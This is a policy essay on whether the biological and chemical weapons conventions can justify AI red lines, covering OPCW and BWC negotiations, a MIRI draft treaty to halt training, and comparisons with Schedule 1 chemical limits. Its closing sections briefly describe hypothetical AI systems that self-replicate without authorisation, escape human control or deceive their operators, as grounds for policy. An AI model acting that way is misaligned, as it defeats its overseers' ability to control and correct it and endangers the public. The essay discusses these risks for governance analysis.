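The whole group supported all sixteen recommendations in the OPCW report. Eight concern how the organisation might use AI in its own work. The scientists recommend software to read and organise members' declarations, with experts checking the results, as well as a secure chatbot for inspectors, simulated chemical plants for training, and better tools for identifying chemicals. They also suggest using AI to look for ways to make warfare agents from unlisted ingredients, which could reveal gaps in the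 OPCW's inspections before somebody exploits them.

To limit misuse, the scientists recommend that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that do not check who their users are. OPCW staff would talk to these companies about the risks. The scientists also describe measures the companies could take, such as verifying a customer's identity and purpose, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. They present these measures as good practice to encourage, though a regulator could quite easily turn them into rules.

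The OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", they write, though it could contribute to certification standards. They do not claim that the CWC covers AI models or recommend that members interpret it that way. The study is not a legal ruling, since the director-general asked its authors, who are scientists and technologists, about technology. But it is the organisation's most detailed study of the subject, and it does not support the argument that the CWC already restricts AI models.

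Members could give the OPCW such a mandate by a decision of the annual conference, and campaigners have asked for something similar. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) urged delegates at the November 2025 conference to take "proactive measures" on AI under the treaty.

The November 2026 conference does not appear to have taken any decision on AI. The agenda reported in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* was largely routine: the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council, a review of the previous year's work and cooperation on peaceful chemistry. In a speech published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain said the Council had unanimously backed a revised budget and a decision to improve the OPCW's analysis of biological toxins. Britain also welcomed a return to 241 industry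 inspections a year and called for "substantial reform" of verification at the 2028 Review Conference. That conference is the next obvious occasion for members to act on the AI report.

### Where AI stands under the BWC

The 2022 BWC Review Conference set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including possible legally binding measures. The group works by consensus. On the final evening of its December 2024 session, one state undid much of the year's progress, according to an article that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The August 2025 and February 2026 sessions both ended with only procedural reports.

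The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, focused his opening remarks in August 2026 on AI. He cited recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse. "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters," he told delegates, as quoted in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

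The text that members were negotiating was much vaguer. The recommendations on science in the October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) refer to "emerging and converging technologies" and do not name AI. Most encourage voluntary steps, such as scanning for new dangers and sharing national approaches. The most promising sentence says that members should consider national circumstances and relevant international instruments when developing "necessary measures at the national level to prohibit and prevent" the misuse of biology through such technologies. This echoes Article IV. If a Review Conference adopted the sentence, governments could cite it as evidence that Article IV covers the risks from AI, although the reference to "national circumstances" would leave each government a good deal of freedom.

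Members also plan a permanent mechanism for scientific advice, partly modelled on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (CBW Events, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections*, 2025). In August 2026 they agreed on a paragraph that would allow temporary working groups under this mechanism. The BWC could then have its own expert group on AI, though it would probably start work at least two years after the OPCW's.

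By the end of that session, members had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. But they accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will adopt the whole report, and if they don't, none has to stand by what it accepted earlier. The remaining disputes were also the hard ones, including whether verification should be legally binding, how far the new bodies should need consensus, and what to do about trade restrictions. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also held up several paragraphs in August.

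Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session was to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Members were then to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. If that conference produces nothing on AI, the next review conference that could do so is not expected until 2032.

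Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Using the Protocol might help with investigations of alleged attacks, but it would do little for AI, since it covers only the use of weapons in war.

### The American verification proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. The idea surprised many people because the United States had opposed verification of the BWC since 2001.

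The government has published little about how the system would work. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in a personal newsletter, not an official source, describes what such monitoring might involve. Software would search genetic databases for signs of engineering, and scientific papers and patents for suspicious lines of research. It would also look for unusual patterns in DNA orders, equipment purchases and flows of money, and analyse readings from air and water sensors. The essay reports that the State Department has since discussed specific applications at meetings in Geneva.

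There is little sign of progress in the negotiations. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. During the session, the American delegation questioned the words "legally binding" in the text on verification. A government can, without contradiction, favour monitoring software and oppose a treaty that admits inspectors. But other members can't yet tell whether Washington is offering a shared international system or a tool of its own.

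Such a system would also have trouble applying the general purpose criterion. Software could detect that a laboratory had bought a large fermenter and ordered an unusual gene, but a vaccine maker might do both. Somebody would still have to ask the laboratory for an explanation, and the BWC gives no inspector the right to do so. Members would also need to trust whoever chose the data and trained the model, which would be difficult if the system were American and the suspect Russian or Iranian.

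The proposal is mostly irrelevant to supporters of AI red lines because it would use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons and would place no limit on AI models.

### The promise of peaceful cooperation

Many developing countries rely on the promises of peaceful cooperation in Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC, and they fear that rich countries will use new controls to keep valuable technology for themselves.

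The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has argued for decades that export restrictions beyond what the treaties require are discriminatory. It wants a legally binding protocol for the BWC that covers both cooperation and verification. China takes a similar position on exports. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging states to lift undue restrictions on technology for peaceful uses in developing countries.

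Iran and Cuba made the complaint more concrete at a meeting during the Working Group's August 2024 session. YJC's *صدای واحد ایران و کوبا در افشای پیامدهای تحریمهای غیرقانونی آمریکا* describes how scientists from Iran's Pasteur Institute presented hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines they had produced with Cuban colleagues, and explained how American sanctions obstructed such work. The article presents the sanctions as a breach of the BWC. YJC is an Iranian state outlet and takes the government's side, but vaccines are clearly among the peaceful uses that Article X is meant to promote.

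The same dispute was probably the most difficult in the Working Group in August 2026. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge export refusals, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. India and Norway led private talks on it. Members agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers after redrafting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted, but they left one of its sub-paragraphs unresolved. India separately wanted any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner".

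Exporting countries reply that the conventions protect only peaceful exchange. Article III of the BWC forbids them to transfer banned items to anyone, and they can't obey it without checking how their customers intend to use what they buy. The rights in Article XI of the CWC are "subject to the provisions" of that convention. Exporting countries add that controls help honest trade, because companies sell more willingly when they trust the buyer.

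This reply works well for a virus sample or a tonne of a listed chemical, because an official can examine one buyer and one purpose. It is weaker for a general-purpose AI model, because a government that withholds the model to prevent its use for weapons also withholds help with vaccines, crops and medical training. Since a few countries host nearly all the leading developers, a rule that looks neutral could leave other countries dependent on those few.

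The objection is strongest against an export ban aimed at particular countries. Articles X and XI would be easier to reconcile with a requirement that every developer test its models and add safeguards before release, wherever its customers live. Members could also offer wider access to AI in return. According to the OPCW (2025), participants at the Rabat conference stressed that all regions should have access to the benefits of AI, and the OPCW's working group has since proposed "twinning" members that have advanced AI with those that are starting out. A similar arrangement for biology could give vetted laboratories in poorer countries access to models that are too dangerous to release openly. Iran and Cuba might still object, because under American sanctions their laboratories would probably never pass the vetting.

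## Do the bans justify limits on training AI models?

Many supporters of red lines want to stop developers from building certain AI models at all. Neither convention contains that idea, and anything their members are likely to agree on about AI would fall well short of it. Arguing from a ban on biological weapons to a halt in training requires several extra premises, and a government can accept the early ones and reject the last.

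Five possible rules illustrate where the argument needs those premises. The mildest would forbid people to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Three stricter rules would require AI systems to refuse to help, require developers to test their models before release, and forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a capability threshold. The strictest would halt training at that threshold.

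### From a ban on use to a halt in training

A ban on using AI to make these weapons is justified as long as the conventions apply regardless of how the weapons are made. Hardly any government would dispute that they do, because both treaties cover agents whatever their method of production. Critics could fairly call the ban redundant, although an AI agreement might add something practical, such as a duty to help foreign police obtain a suspect's chatbot records.

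A duty to refuse is harder to derive because it assumes that a supplier should withhold help before knowing why someone wants it. The conventions permit peaceful work with dangerous germs, and a chatbot usually can't tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. Microbiologists and toxicologists would object that blanket refusals obstruct lawful work, and critics might add that much of the material has been in libraries for decades. These objections are much weaker if the rule is narrow. Few people with peaceful purposes need complete instructions for producing a nerve agent, and those who do mostly work for institutions that can verify their identity. A developer could give them a separate version of the model and refuse such requests from everyone else. Developers would then use a person's identity as evidence of purpose, much as inspectors use the quantity of a chemical.

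Mandatory testing assumes that governments must look for danger in products that nobody built as weapons. The CWC partly supports this, since it already requires declarations and inspections of ordinary chemical plants, but the BWC has nothing similar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, describes one possible rule. Developers would run specified tests of how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, they would have to reduce it, and show through further tests that they had done so, before deploying the model on a large scale.

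Companies would object to the cost of testing and the exposure of their secrets, and some governments would rather control laboratories and DNA suppliers. But a government can hardly make reasonable efforts against a danger it hasn't measured, and testing doesn't stop anyone from releasing a harmless model. A more serious difficulty, which Baker and colleagues raise themselves, is that the rule might fail to achieve its aim even if inspectors confirm that a model scored below the limit on a test. For example, a test of exam questions could miss a model's ability to coach a novice through laboratory work.

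A ban on publishing weights would keep a mostly beneficial product from everyone because a few people would misuse it. Companies that publish their models would object, as would universities that can't afford to build their own and countries that rely on the conventions' promise of peaceful cooperation. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks. Supporters of a ban can answer that published weights can't be recalled, and that requiring models to refuse to help with weapons would achieve little if anyone could download a model and train it to stop refusing.

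Supporters of a halt in training assume that nobody should have the capability, not even a company that secures the weights and uses the model only for medical research. Most leading developers would dispute that, and so would governments that fear falling behind. Supporters can point out that thieves may copy the weights, or that the company may come under new owners or decide to use the model differently.

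If weapons are the only concern, however, developers have narrower remedies. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small language models. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and lost little ability elsewhere, and the effect withstood a good deal of retraining. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, so filtering is only a partial remedy. But a government that cited biological weapons to justify halting all training would have to explain why it had not tried filtering first.

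### Purpose and capability

Suppose two laboratories train identical models on identical data, one to design vaccines and the other to choose a pathogen for a warhead. Under Article I of the BWC, only the second is developing a weapon. A training halt would stop both because it bans a capability regardless of its purpose. A government that cites the BWC to justify the halt is therefore relying on a treaty that does not prohibit the vaccine laboratory's work.

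Intentions are hard to prove and models can change hands, which are good reasons to want a rule based on what a model can do. But a rule about training has to apply before there is a model to test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a global halt. They would prefer to limit training by capability, but write that nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained, so their treaty limits computing power instead.

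Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also sees the appeal of capability limits, which would target the danger itself instead of a proxy for it. But he notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels robustly enough to withstand developers' attempts to get around them.

The MIRI draft also makes a developer's actual purpose irrelevant, though it keeps the language of purpose. Under the conventions, a government can still try to justify a suspiciously large stock of a toxin. Under Article II of the draft, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer who could prove that it wanted only a better cancer model would still be in breach.

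Governments have accepted a similar limit for the smallpox virus. After a laboratory outbreak in Birmingham in 1978, countries gave up their remaining samples, and by 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially kept any. Scientists elsewhere may not hold the virus, however good their reasons. But states arranged this through the World Health Organization and their own laws rather than by reading it into the BWC. They also lost very little, since vaccination had already eradicated the disease and few laboratories needed the virus.

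### The nearest precedent: Schedule 1 chemicals

The CWC limits even legitimate uses of some chemicals. Members may have Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, mustard agents and ricin, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and each country may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time. According to the WTO, members may transfer these chemicals only to other members, which may not pass them on to a third country.

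The treaty's verification annex, as published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), also limits equipment. A member that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres and on production lines that cannot run continuously. Smaller amounts may be made elsewhere in some cases, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it. When Novichok agents were added to the schedule in 2020, the OPCW (2020) referred members to these existing provisions to work out what they had to declare.

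The CWC shows that states will restrict even peaceful work when the material is dangerous enough. Saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, is on Schedule 1 even though it has diagnostic uses. In 1999 members relaxed the rules so that a laboratory could send up to five milligrams abroad for medical or diagnostic purposes without the usual 30 days' notice.

For AI, the obvious counterpart of a quantity is the amount of computation used in training, which developers count in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the counterpart of a facility is a data centre. The MIRI draft uses both.

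| | CWC rules for Schedule 1 chemicals | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | One tonne per country at any time | 10²⁴ operations per training run |
| Small amounts | No declaration for laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | No approval for training runs under 10²² operations |
| Location | Mainly one small-scale facility, which the state approves and declares | Declared, monitored sites for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
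| Transfers | Only to other members | Chips normally refused to non-members |
| Permitted purposes | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Any purpose below the limit; special permission above it, for example for medical technology |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could reach the draft's lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Somebody with an undeclared cluster could therefore do small experiments, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model. The draft also has a counterpart to the rule against continuous production lines. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them.

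The comparison between capping chemicals and capping AI training fails because their peaceful uses differ. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists "little or no use for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" as one criterion for placing a chemical on Schedule 1. A low cap on VX, a Schedule 1 chemical, deprives society of almost nothing. A cap on training general AI models would affect all of their many lawful uses.

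The CWC regulates chemicals with large peaceful uses less strictly than it regulates nerve agents such as VX. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it in huge quantities to make plastics. It is on Schedule 3, under which companies may make any amount if their governments declare the larger plants and accept inspections. A general AI model is more like phosgene than VX because it has large peaceful uses, so the CWC's logic supports declaring and testing such models better than it supports a halt.

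Computation is also a poorer measure of danger than weight. Ten kilograms of sarin can kill more people than one kilogram, but a model trained with ten times the computation is not ten times as useful to someone planning a chemical attack. Gupta and Reddie argue that small, specialised systems can perform serious military tasks, citing Ukraine's use of models roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so they would also restrict research into them. The CWC has no equivalent restriction, since it explicitly permits research for peaceful purposes.

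Finally, a developer can copy a trained model without limit, unlike a chemist, who must make each additional gram of VX. A cap on stocks would therefore do little to restrict AI. The limit has to apply to training, before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be.

### How the draft agreements use weapons treaties

Article I of the MIRI draft would bar each member from developing artificial superintelligence or letting anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues compare this core duty with Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states with nuclear weapons promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire them. The BWC's assistance clause uses the same three verbs.

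They find those words too weak. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal, but the treaty still kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. They argue that with superintelligence, a single failure anywhere could be fatal. Their draft therefore obliges members to help other members prevent its development in non-member countries, or at least not to impede them. Members must also avoid anything that "materially" advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The draft gives the older formula a smaller role, in a clause that forbids members to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it.

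The most detailed draft agreement to halt AI training treats a weapons treaty's assistance clause as an inadequate model, and its preamble cites the danger of human extinction rather than the ban on biological or chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues cite precedents throughout, but they write that a precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

The MIRI draft borrows mainly procedure from the CWC, including challenge inspections, but it reverses the voting rule. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consensus of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. To compensate, the draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services to verify compliance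 independently.

The draft's enforcement clause departs further from the conventions, which refer serious violations to the United Nations. It would let a member sabotage or bomb another country's AI hardware as a last resort, if there were credible evidence of a forbidden project. Members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Nothing in the BWC or the CWC supports such a power, and many governments would reject the whole agreement over it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

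Finke asks when a prohibition should end, a question the weapons bans never had to answer. He looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties, including the BWC, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The BWC didn't need them, since nobody expects anthrax bombs to become safe. But most supporters of a training halt want it to last only until researchers know how to control advanced AI. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that called the halt an application of the BWC would have trouble explaining why the halt needed an expiry date when the BWC's prohibition is permanent.

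### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Red-line documents often refer to "weapons of mass destruction" and so extend the argument to weapons that the conventions do not cover.

The NPT does not ban nuclear weapons outright. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith but have no deadline. Its ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't prevent the United States from helping Britain with its arsenal. AI companies may also lawfully work for the nuclear-weapon states' programmes. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war. A ban on AI that "facilitates" nuclear weapons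 could cover such work, so it would go far beyond existing law.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons completely and forbids members to assist "anyone" with them, as the CWC does for chemical weapons. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. Resolution 1540, by contrast, requires every state to keep nuclear weapons from non-state actors. A red line against AI helping terrorists build an atomic bomb therefore has strong legal support, but one that also covered the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear states would have very little.

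No treaty specifically bans radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban in 1979, but the negotiations never produced a treaty. Resolution 1540 does not mention these weapons. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its members to punish people who make radioactive devices to kill or injure. It would be a better authority for an AI rule on radiological weapons than the BWC or the CWC.

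The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" obscures these differences. A United Nations commission defined it in 1948 to include atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons of comparable effect, but the definition did not ban them. In 1996, the International Court of Justice observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, such as the BWC and the CWC. It found no comparable general ban on nuclear weapons, and could not decide whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake.

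The term "weapon of mass destruction" can also be so broad that it means little. American criminal law applies it to ordinary bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one because of his pressure-cooker bombs. Drafters who want to rely on existing law would do better to name each weapon and the treaty that covers it.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

No arms treaty bans cyberweapons. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms under which states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Many states have also joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which is in one respect more relevant to AI than either weapons treaty because it explicitly covers computer programs. Members must make it an offence to produce or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer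 crimes, if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. The offence again depends on purpose, so it would not cover a general AI model that happens to be good at hacking.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a much broader example of a possible rule, a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers include systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. They cite no treaty for this rule, which is based on what a system can do.

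Weapons law provides no precedent for red lines on self-replication and loss of control. The organisers nevertheless ask for more here than on weapons, where their example covers only deployment. They would prohibit both the development and the deployment of systems that replicate without authorisation, or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control. They cite supporting statements by scientists and civil society groups, and seem to think the danger itself can justify limits on development.

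It seems sounder to base limits on the danger itself than on the BWC. If an AI system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, governments would have reason to prevent it whether or not diplomats foresaw the problem in 1972. They would still have to show that the danger was real, which the BWC can't help them do.

### What borrowing costs

Using the conventions to justify a training halt could damage them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared several international security arrangements and found that they attract members partly by sharing benefits, as the OPCW does by supporting peaceful chemistry. A government that joined the BWC expecting to be free to pursue peaceful biology might regard a halt in the treaty's name as a change to the terms it accepted. It could delay other treaty business in protest, or ignore the new reading.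 If several members openly ignored one alleged duty under the BWC, others might find it easier to disregard the rest. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the BWC's lack of verification has already undermined it, so it is poorly equipped to handle a dispute about what happens inside data centres.

Supporters could reply that a treaty also loses authority if its members ignore a new route to the weapons it bans. That is a good argument for interpreting the duty to prevent private weapon making to include model refusals and testing, because neither takes away the right to do peaceful work. The argument is much weaker for a halt to training. Governments that want a halt would do less harm by negotiating it separately from the BWC.

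The other drawback is that the red line would cover only the dangers named in older treaties. A developer could filter the biology and chemistry out of its training data, pass every test for weapons capabilities, and still build a system that deceives its operators or attacks power grids. Governments might then believe they had dealt with dangerous AI when they had dealt with only part of it. This would be a poor result for people who fear loss of control most, and it could use up political attention that they need for their own proposals.

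A narrow agreement could still be a useful first step. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their plan, as happened with nuclear weapons. States agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the NPT entered into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty reducing strategic arsenals in 1991, 35 years after the statute. In some of the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite, AI automates AI research between 2028 and 2033, so governments that started with an agreement on weapons and left loss of control for later might not have time to address it.
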